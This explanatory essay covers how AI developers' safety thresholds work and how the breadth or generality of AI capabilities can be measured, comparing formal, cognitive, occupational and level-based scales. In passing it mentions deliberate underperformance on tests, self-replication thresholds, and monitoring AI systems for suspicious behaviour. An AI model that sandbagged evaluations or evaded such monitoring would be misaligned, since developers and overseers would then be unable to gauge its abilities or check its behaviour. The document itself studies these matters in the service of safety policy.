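# Measuring how general AI capabilities are, and using breadth in safety thresholds

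## Capability thresholds and the meaning of generality

Safety frameworks are published policies in which AI developers set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they will respond if a model gains them. The main element of these policies is the capability threshold, a description written in advance of something a model might become able to do, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters on its answers. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic's post on the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common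 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and nine specify how often the developer should test its models.

Nearly every threshold concerns a single area, such as biology, cyberattacks or AI research, and developers check it mainly with tests from that area. But the same system that answers a question about virology also writes software, drafts contracts and plans errands. A system's generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks it can do at a stated level of performance. Thresholds seldom include it.

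### From threat to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) shows how the parts combine. The company announced in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold. The wording comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

A threshold starts from a threat model, an account of how an ability could cause harm. Anthropic worries that AI systems could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, and that the resulting rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now the company tests only for AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there and because the field is easier to assess than the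 others. AI research also poses a distinct danger because faster progress in AI would bring on all the other threats sooner.

The capability threshold applies in either of two cases. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the usual pace. The pace must be double both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

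"Double" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means a gain of about 81 times within a year, not 18.

No single test corresponds to this description. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in October 2024, arguing that they can miss emerging risks or be triggered well before a model is dangerous, and it now gathers evidence and argues a case. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the episode, reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*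 (2026) therefore calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. No estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the definition counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But expectations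 are hard to audit, and Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It plans systematic checks of how Claude tends to behave, and it must obtain an outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report on a model this capable. These duties are looser than the original if-then rule, which required stricter protections for any model above a given level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a more demanding list of measures for the whole industry, which it declines to adopt alone.

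Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then define a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Early warning tests measure how close a model is to this level. An alert threshold adds a safety margin and is meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

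Developers can rarely be certain that a model has crossed a threshold when they must decide how to respond, and they have begun to act without that certainty. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, covers a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also covers a model that can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that after a few days of internal tests it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. That is much weaker than finding that Astra had reached it, but it was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on the model that fell short of new security rules and to monitor every use in which the model acts as an agent.

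### The areas the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three main documents now in use. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the framework remains the foundation of its approach, alongside a newer document it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

| Developer | Version | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D |
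| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D and misalignment |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI research. OpenAI and Google also have a separate threshold for cyber attacks, but Anthropic's four thresholds do not include one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists abilities that might one day get a threshold, including long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance on tests.

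Thresholds differ even when they cover the same area. Google's threshold for full automation is a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's is a model that can do the work of its whole research staff, at up to five times the cost. A model that could do all of this work at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but arguably not Google's.

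Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also divided by risk area, with separate chapters on weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. Each chapter has its own threat models and assessment against the critical level. Google acknowledges that some abilities cut across these areas. Its framework lists agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding as abilities that any risk assessment will have to examine, but it sets no threshold for their combination.

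### What the tests can register

A task-specific evaluation tests one skill or one threat-related task, such as exploiting a given software flaw. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare models. A benchmark can be task-specific or span dozens of school and university subjects.

Testers can't measure most dangerous abilities directly, because no developer will give a model to a would-be poisoner to see whether it helps. They instead use a proxy, something measurable that they hope correlates with the ability. For example, they may use questions about laboratory procedure to estimate whether a model can guide a novice through real laboratory work. The proxy may overestimate this ability if the model knows the procedure but fails to notice the novice's mistakes, or underestimate it if the model answers the questions poorly but can still give useful help.

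Tests also become saturated when models score too high for the tests to measure further improvement. If last year's model answered 97 of 100 questions correctly and this year's answers 98, the scores do not show whether the new model is slightly better or vastly better.

Both problems occur together in biology, where Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are only proxies, so passing them is weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

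It has also become harder to judge whether models cross thresholds for AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on METR's tests of publicly available models and found the relevant abilities harder to measure as they grew.

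### What generality is

To put a figure on generality, a tester has to fix two things: a set of tasks and a performance level, or depth, that counts as doing a task well enough. Testers often set the level by reference to a human group, such as "as well as a typical professional". Generality is then the share of tasks on which the system reaches the level:

generality = (tasks at or above the level) ÷ (all tasks in the set)

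The share of tasks a system can do at a given level changes with the choice of tasks and level, sometimes drastically. For this reason, *Levels of AGI*, a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers, grades systems on depth and breadth together. The simple share also leaves out how much tasks differ in importance and how much they overlap. Any serious breadth scale (a scale that places systems by their generality) has to account for both.

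Calling a system "general" means little without a required level of performance. People often take high average performance for generality, but systems with the same average can differ in how many tasks they perform at the required level. Suppose System A scores 100 out of 100 on six tasks and 0 on four others, while System B scores 60 on all ten, so both average 60. If the required level is 50, A meets it on six tasks and B on all ten, so B is more general. If the required level is 90, A still meets it on six tasks but B meets it on none, so A is more general.

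Generality concerns what a system can do now, so it also differs from the ability to learn new tasks. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, taught itself chess, shogi and Go from little more than the rules, but each trained copy played only one of the three. Each copy was therefore narrow, even though the training method worked for several games. A system that learns quickly may become general soon, which is a reason to test learning separately.

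Autonomy is the capacity to work for a long time without human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner has considerable autonomy but does only one job, while a chatbot that answers single questions on law, medicine and plumbing, and only when asked, is broad but has hardly any autonomy. Developers have usually tested autonomy separately. Anthropic's early policy had a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive independently. In October 2024, the company reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation.

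Being used in many settings does not make a system general. Hospitals, courts, hotels and call centres may all run the same translation program, but it still does only one task. Counting customers or industries measures how widely a product is used.

### Narrow thresholds, general models

Real harms tend to require several abilities at once. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team that uses a model for the whole job, from designing the agent through verification and formulation to dissemination, and a test of any one stage covers only that stage. This is the main reason to suspect that a list of narrow tests could miss something that a measure of breadth would catch. An obvious objection is that breadth is irrelevant and developers should simply write better narrow tests, since a model that can only design toxins might be very dangerous, while one that does a thousand office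 tasks passably might be harmless.

Broad measures already inform safety decisions indirectly. The acceleration case in Anthropic's research threshold concerns progress in AI capabilities as a whole, which developers now track with indexes computed from many benchmarks. Google consults general benchmarks to decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need a full assessment. EU regulators use the amount of computation used in training as an early sign that a model is general. None of these is a threshold for breadth itself. Adding one might make the existing thresholds more robust, or the breadth scale might suffer from the same poor proxies and saturation as the tests it was meant to support.

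## Choosing the tasks and grading breadth in levels

Any measure of generality needs a list of tasks, and two people with different lists can rank the same systems in opposite orders. A model that writes software and answers legal questions looks broad when measured on a list of office tasks, but much narrower on a list that includes calming a toddler and repairing a roof. The weights matter as much as the list. If roof repair counts ten times as much as contract law, the model looks even narrower.

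Researchers have drawn their lists of tasks from four main sources: every problem a computer could pose, everything humans can do, the mental abilities psychologists have catalogued, and the work people are paid for.

### Every task a computer could pose

One way to avoid picking tasks is to count all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn the phrase into a formula. An agent (a program, an animal or a person) acts, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward, over and over. Almost any game or job fits this pattern. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The agent's score is

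Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 50-bit description has a weight of about one quadrillionth.

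The list of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

The results match intuition in easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well only at chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

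However, nobody can compute Υ. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program that computes μ, and no general method can do that, because some shorter candidates keep running and we can't always tell whether they will eventually stop with the right answer. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of programs instead. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test, which they call "not straightforward".

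A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translator program, a constant that theorists can ignore for many purposes. But here K is in the exponent, so a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

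Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can matter arbitrarily much. Their construction puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one chosen policy, and gives no further reward once the agent deviates. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score, even pressing the same button forever. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on the original machine, can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. These machines are contrived, but ruling them out requires a principled account of which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of one.

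Even with a reasonable reference machine, *Universal Intelligence* weights environments oddly. It counts every environment, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on those with descriptions of 100 bits or fewer, while almost all environments need more. Running a laboratory or breaking into a company's network would surely need far more, so the tasks behind capability thresholds would hardly affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The measure is now used mainly as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines AI progress as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score but doesn't compute one.

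### Tasks within human reach

The No Free Lunch theorem states that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged equally over all possible problems. An agent can therefore be good at many things only if some problems count more than others. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses human experience as the standard, defining generality as the ability to cope with unforeseen tasks across its whole range. He reserves "universality" for the ability to handle any task that anything could practically tackle in our universe.

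People are specialists on the wider measure. They struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest city next. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, collects such examples to argue that humans are not general intelligences at all. He adds that a single agent combining the AI abilities of 2020 would, on average, outperform any individual person across all possible problems. This claim sounds absurd mostly because we judge breadth by the things people do.

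Chollet's definition also includes the ability to learn. With unlimited training data, developers can reach any level of skill at chess without producing a program that can learn draughts. A human champion had to learn chess with a general-purpose mind, so chess skill is evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine. The boundary he draws around human experience is still useful for measuring present abilities, but a tester who adopts it must decide how much weight to give each kind of task within it, such as conversation or carpentry.

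### Mental abilities and paid work

Psychologists have spent a century sorting human performance into a small number of abilities, and several teams have borrowed their lists to measure AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes ten domains from a leading theory of human cognition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI about as broad and capable as a person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A method designed for EU regulators also starts from cognitive domains.

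These lists are short enough to test, and they have a stated rationale. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with a serious weakness in any of their faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They don't claim their list is definitive, because they expect that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines and that machines have others that people lack. They also leave out response speed because it depends partly on hardware, although a system that takes six hours to book a flight is less useful than one that takes a minute. Any equal weighting also depends on how the faculties are divided. If a tester splits memory into storage and retrieval, memory makes up two elevenths of the total instead of one tenth.

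Paid work seems to be a more concrete source of tasks. The US occupational database O*NET lists thousands of job tasks, and some developers build tests from such work. The tasks could be weighted by wages or hours worked. But paid work leaves out unpaid activities and crime. Occupational lists don't include "release a pathogen", though they may include many of the laboratory skills involved.

Weighting by money can also give badly wrong results. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) discusses a leaked document according to which OpenAI and Microsoft privately treated a system as AGI if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. The paper notes that by this standard, BlackRock's investment software Aladdin, and probably Google's advertising algorithms, would be far more general than any language model.

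### One task or many?

Even if everyone agreed to use paid work, they would still have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social network. Its task could be described as "social media", which covers nearly everything people talk about, as "translation", or as "predicting the next word", which is all the model does at each step. The model looks very general on the broadest description and very narrow on the last one. On the broadest description, encryption software would even count as more general than the translator, because it handles every message on the network and much else besides.

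Their own solution is to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, using the functions it offers to other programs as a guide. This works for ordinary software with a list of functions. But a language model may offer only one function, which takes text and returns text. Counting that as one task would rate a system that can draft a will and debug a web page as no broader than a calculator's square-root function.

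The EU came up against this problem while drafting its AI Act, when lawmakers needed to distinguish general-purpose AI from systems with a fixed purpose. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, review the proposals. Moës suggested in 2022, as a temporary definition, that a system should count as general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of tasks, for instance ten or more, from an official EU list without substantial modification. No such list existed. Uuk and colleagues looked for substitutes and found, among others, the following:

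| List | Entries | Ten tasks as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET task statements | about 19,500 | 0.05% |
| O*NET intermediate work activities | about 300 | 3.3% |
| BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models | 213 | 4.7% |

The two O*NET lists describe the same range of work, but the long list has about 65 times as many entries, so ten entries are a much smaller share of it. The long list also contains near-duplicates, such as "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them. Some BIG-bench entries are as small as identifying the legal moves in a chess position. BIG-bench also covers only language, so a system that recognises images and drives a robot arm might score zero.

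Whether the translator meets the ten-task rule depends on how translation is counted. If "translation" is one entry, the program does one task and falls well short. If each direction between two languages is an entry, the same program, handling five languages, does 5 × 4 = 20 tasks, twice the threshold. Uuk and colleagues warn that a numerical threshold gives developers an incentive to argue for whichever count keeps them out of the law. The count also ignores performance, so a basic autocomplete program could be credited with writing the rest of a complex report because it can, in principle, do so.

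A more detailed official list would reduce some disagreement. It could merge near-duplicates and fix the size of a task, perhaps by how long a person needs to do it. But someone would have to update it as new kinds of work appeared, and each revision could change a system's measured generality even if the system stayed the same.

### Replacing intelligence with generality

Intelligence is even harder to define, and in *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that testers should measure generality instead. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, that a system should do many kinds of task; stability, that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability; and realism, that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. They keep only generality.

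Part of their evidence is that models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, do not reliably score higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason not to treat puzzle scores as a guide to usefulness. It is weaker evidence against intelligence as such, since people may prefer an answer for its tone.

The rest is conceptual. Dhar and her co-authors imagine three engineers, each designing a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for all three sports. Another decides in advance to focus on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. A third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden trait, but it assumes that the demands conflict. If scores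 on many real tests rise and fall together, a single underlying number might predict performance on new tasks quite well, which can only be checked with data.

Their definition of generality is an average:

generality of M = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up. The counting problem is how to choose Q. Suppose a model scores 0.9 at translation and 0.3 at bookkeeping. If these count as two equally likely tasks, the model's generality is 0.6. If translation into four languages counts as four tasks, with the same score on each and all five tasks equally likely, its generality is (4 × 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.78.

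Dhar and colleagues ask testers to specify a "diverse and representative sample" of tasks, but a sample can only be representative of some population, and that population is hard to choose. Legg and Hutter's score has essentially the same form, with program length determining Q. So does the average score on a fixed benchmark, if Q covers only the tasks in that benchmark. Generality therefore differs from stability mostly in the tester's willingness to change Q as the world changes. Changing Q is useful, especially once models saturate a test, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

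Dhar and colleagues know that an average can mislead, since one model may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and propose the inverse of the curve's spread as a direct measure of generality. They write that this quantity does not change when testers relabel tasks. That is true if testers only rename tasks, but splitting tasks can change it. In the example above, if translation and bookkeeping are equally difficult, the curve at that difficulty still moves from 0.6 to 0.78.

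The formula also doesn't measure how many tasks a model can do, because it can give a lower score to a model that can do more. For example, one model might succeed at everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond, while a stronger one succeeds at everything up to difficulty 10. The stronger model can do everything the weaker one can and more, but its curve is wider, so the formula gives it a generality of about 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the weaker model.

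### Grading in words

Verbal levels avoid some of this false precision. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues grade AI systems on both performance and breadth. The lowest performance level, Level 0, is no AI. Emerging is roughly the level of an unskilled person, Competent means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at least the 90th, Virtuoso at least the 99th, and Superhuman better than everyone. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is graded "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and a system that matches a typical skilled adult at most tasks would be "Competent AGI".

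Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. A split between narrow and general puts a self-driving car in the same column as a Go program. They argue that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how narrow or general it is, because problems with a specialised system tend to stay in one sector while a general one can carry them into many. *Levels of AGI* has other readers who wanted a finer division: *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts a "broad" column between the original two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and use five levels above zero:

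| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains |
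| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains |

The counting problem also affects their own grades. AlphaGo gets G.1 because it only plays Go, while a Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 because driving consists of several tasks. But a driver might call driving one task, and a Go teacher might divide Go into openings, local fights and endgames.

Performance levels have a similar weakness. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that phrases like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leave open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. For example, "the 50th percentile of skilled adults" at translating Finnish is a higher standard if the adults are professional translators than if they are anyone who took a course. Readers also disagree about how Morris and colleagues classed the systems of their day. *The Rise and Fall of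 G in AGI* (2026) reports "Competent" narrow AI, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and Aguilera Briones report "Emerging AGI".

The grades below, based on the published definitions, give an idea of how far two careful raters could differ. They cover three current systems: Stockfish, a chess engine; AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins; and Claude Mythos 5.2, a frontier model.

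| System | *Levels of AGI* | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Superhuman Narrow | G.1 or G.2 |
| AlphaFold | Superhuman Narrow, or unclear | G.1 or G.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Emerging AGI, Competent AGI or higher | G.3 or G.4 |

Stockfish beats every human player, so its performance level is easy to assign. Its breadth level is less clear because it also plays Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. A rater who considers Chess960 the same game as chess would choose G.1, but one who considers it a related game could argue for G.2.

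AlphaFold's breadth raises the same kind of question, since its later versions also predict how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules. Its performance level is also unclear, because the grid has no rule for whether to compare it with unaided humans or with structural biologists using their instruments. AlphaFold outperforms all unaided humans, since no one can work out a protein's shape just by reading its sequence, but a calculator also outperforms unaided humans at long division. Structural biologists determine shapes with X-rays and electron microscopes, often over months. AlphaFold is much faster than they are but not always more accurate.

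The frontier model is the hardest to grade. One rater might start from the work people do at a computer, note that such models write software, translate, prove theorems and draft contracts at least as well as a typical professional, and choose Competent AGI or higher, along with G.4. Another might give more weight to whether a model can learn a job over several months and remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that long-term memory storage was a critical weakness of the models they tested in 2025, and a rater who thinks this still holds could choose Emerging AGI and G.3. The higher grades seem more defensible for late 2026, because both scales are based on performance across most tasks or domains, not all of them. Whether a model meets that standard again depends on which tasks or domains are on the list.

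Disagreement about whether a chess engine is at G.1 or G.2 has no consequences, but whether a frontier model is placed at G.3 or G.4 could decide if a safeguard applies. The levels are also too wide to show a model's progress from G.3 towards G.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3, although Claude could also operate a computer.

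## Scoring separate abilities and combining the scores

A benchmark percentage is more precise than a verbal level, but it depends on the questions as much as on the model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on a set of American competition mathematics problems. It would have scored higher on an easier set, and the average does not show which problems it will get wrong.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to measure a model's abilities separately from the demands of the test questions. Their method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), rates how much each question demands of various abilities, then finds the level of demand at which a model starts to fail more often than it succeeds. The result is a capability profile with a separate score for each ability. Zhou and colleagues (2026) published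 a revised version in *Nature*.

### From questions to a profile

A demand level is how much of a given ability a question requires, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). ADeLe has 18 such scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person, both of which can make it harder without requiring more of any ability. For example, a question with ten easy sums gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a question with one, but the arithmetic is no harder. A nineteenth rating measures how difficult the answer is to guess.

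For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, which produced almost 290,000 ratings.

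Next, the model answers all the questions, and the testers plot its success rate against the demand level for each ability. Most questions demand several abilities, so a model might fail an easy calculation because the question also requires advanced chemistry. To limit this problem, the testers keep only the questions at each level whose other demands are no higher than that level. For natural science knowledge, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

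They then fit an S-shaped curve to the points. A standard curve of this kind has the formula

P(success at demand level d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability and a sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. When d equals θ, the exponent is 0 and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%. A model's ability is therefore the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. It will usually answer level-3 questions correctly and usually fail at level 5.

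Llama got 62% of these questions right. If testers repeated the 699 level-5 questions 500 times each, its average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would stay the same. Adding new models would not change its profile either, because each profile uses only one model's results. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the team defined the abilities in advance, whereas statistical indexes extract them from the scores of many models.

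A profile can also explain results that look contradictory. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's answers) scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although both test mathematical reasoning. In the model's profile, the three reasoning abilities are between levels 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 or less, while OlymMATH's hard questions require around level 4 and sometimes 5. The model also did slightly worse on GPQA, a science test, than on the easier half of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning but a lot of scientific knowledge.

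The ratings also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but Zhou and colleagues found that it mostly tests whether a model can pick out the relevant details in the information it is given. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning was a better test of knowledge than of reasoning. None of the 20 benchmarks measured only what its makers intended. Tests for dangerous abilities could easily have the same fault, and a developer would not be able to tell from the score.

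### Predicting success on new tasks

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models. For each one, they trained a small statistical program that estimates the model's chance of success from a question's 19 ratings. They compared these programs with a language model they had trained to make the same prediction from the question's text.

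AUROC measures the program's accuracy. It is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one that it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Questions to predict | From ratings, average of 15 models | From text, average of 15 models | From ratings, OpenAI's o1 only |
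|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The averages give more weight to stronger models. The estimated chances of success were also close to the actual rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. The program that read the text was off by about 12 points on new benchmarks.

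This is good evidence that the scales measure something real, since predictions based on 19 numbers outperform those of a far more resource-intensive method on unfamiliar material. It is weaker evidence for using the scales in safety decisions, because an AUROC of 0.75 is useful for choosing which model to give a job to, but not for ruling out a rare success that would be catastrophic. Prediction also deteriorated most for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Safety teams mostly want to know how strong models will do on unfamiliar tasks, where the method does worst. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to having too few very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that their questions cover.

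The prediction program also doesn't use the 18-number capability profile. It is trained on thousands of the model's own answers, so its success supports the question ratings directly but the profile only indirectly.

### Four domains and one verdict

A profile has to be converted into a yes or no before a rule can use it. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to help decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. All four researchers had also worked on ADeLe.

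They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and keep four domains:

- attention and search, which is finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They acknowledge that a different choice might be defensible. An assessor first decides which tools the model may use, because a calculator or web search can greatly extend what it can do. The assessor then excludes models that can't take instructions for varied tasks, tests the rest in each domain using whichever medium suits the model best, such as text or speech, and records the 50% level, as in ADeLe.

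Burden and colleagues consider several ways to combine the scores. For four scores, the arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of their reciprocals (1 ÷ each score). The alternative to averaging is to set a pass mark for each domain and count the passes.

Suppose a model scores 6, 6, 6 and 1, and the threshold is 4:

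| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (6 + 6 + 6 + 1) ÷ 4 = 4.75 | General-purpose |
| Geometric mean | (6 × 6 × 6 × 1)^(1/4) = 3.83 | Not general-purpose |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/1) = 2.67 | Not general-purpose |
| At least three of four domains at 4 | Three pass | General-purpose |
| All four domains at 4 | One fails | Not general-purpose |

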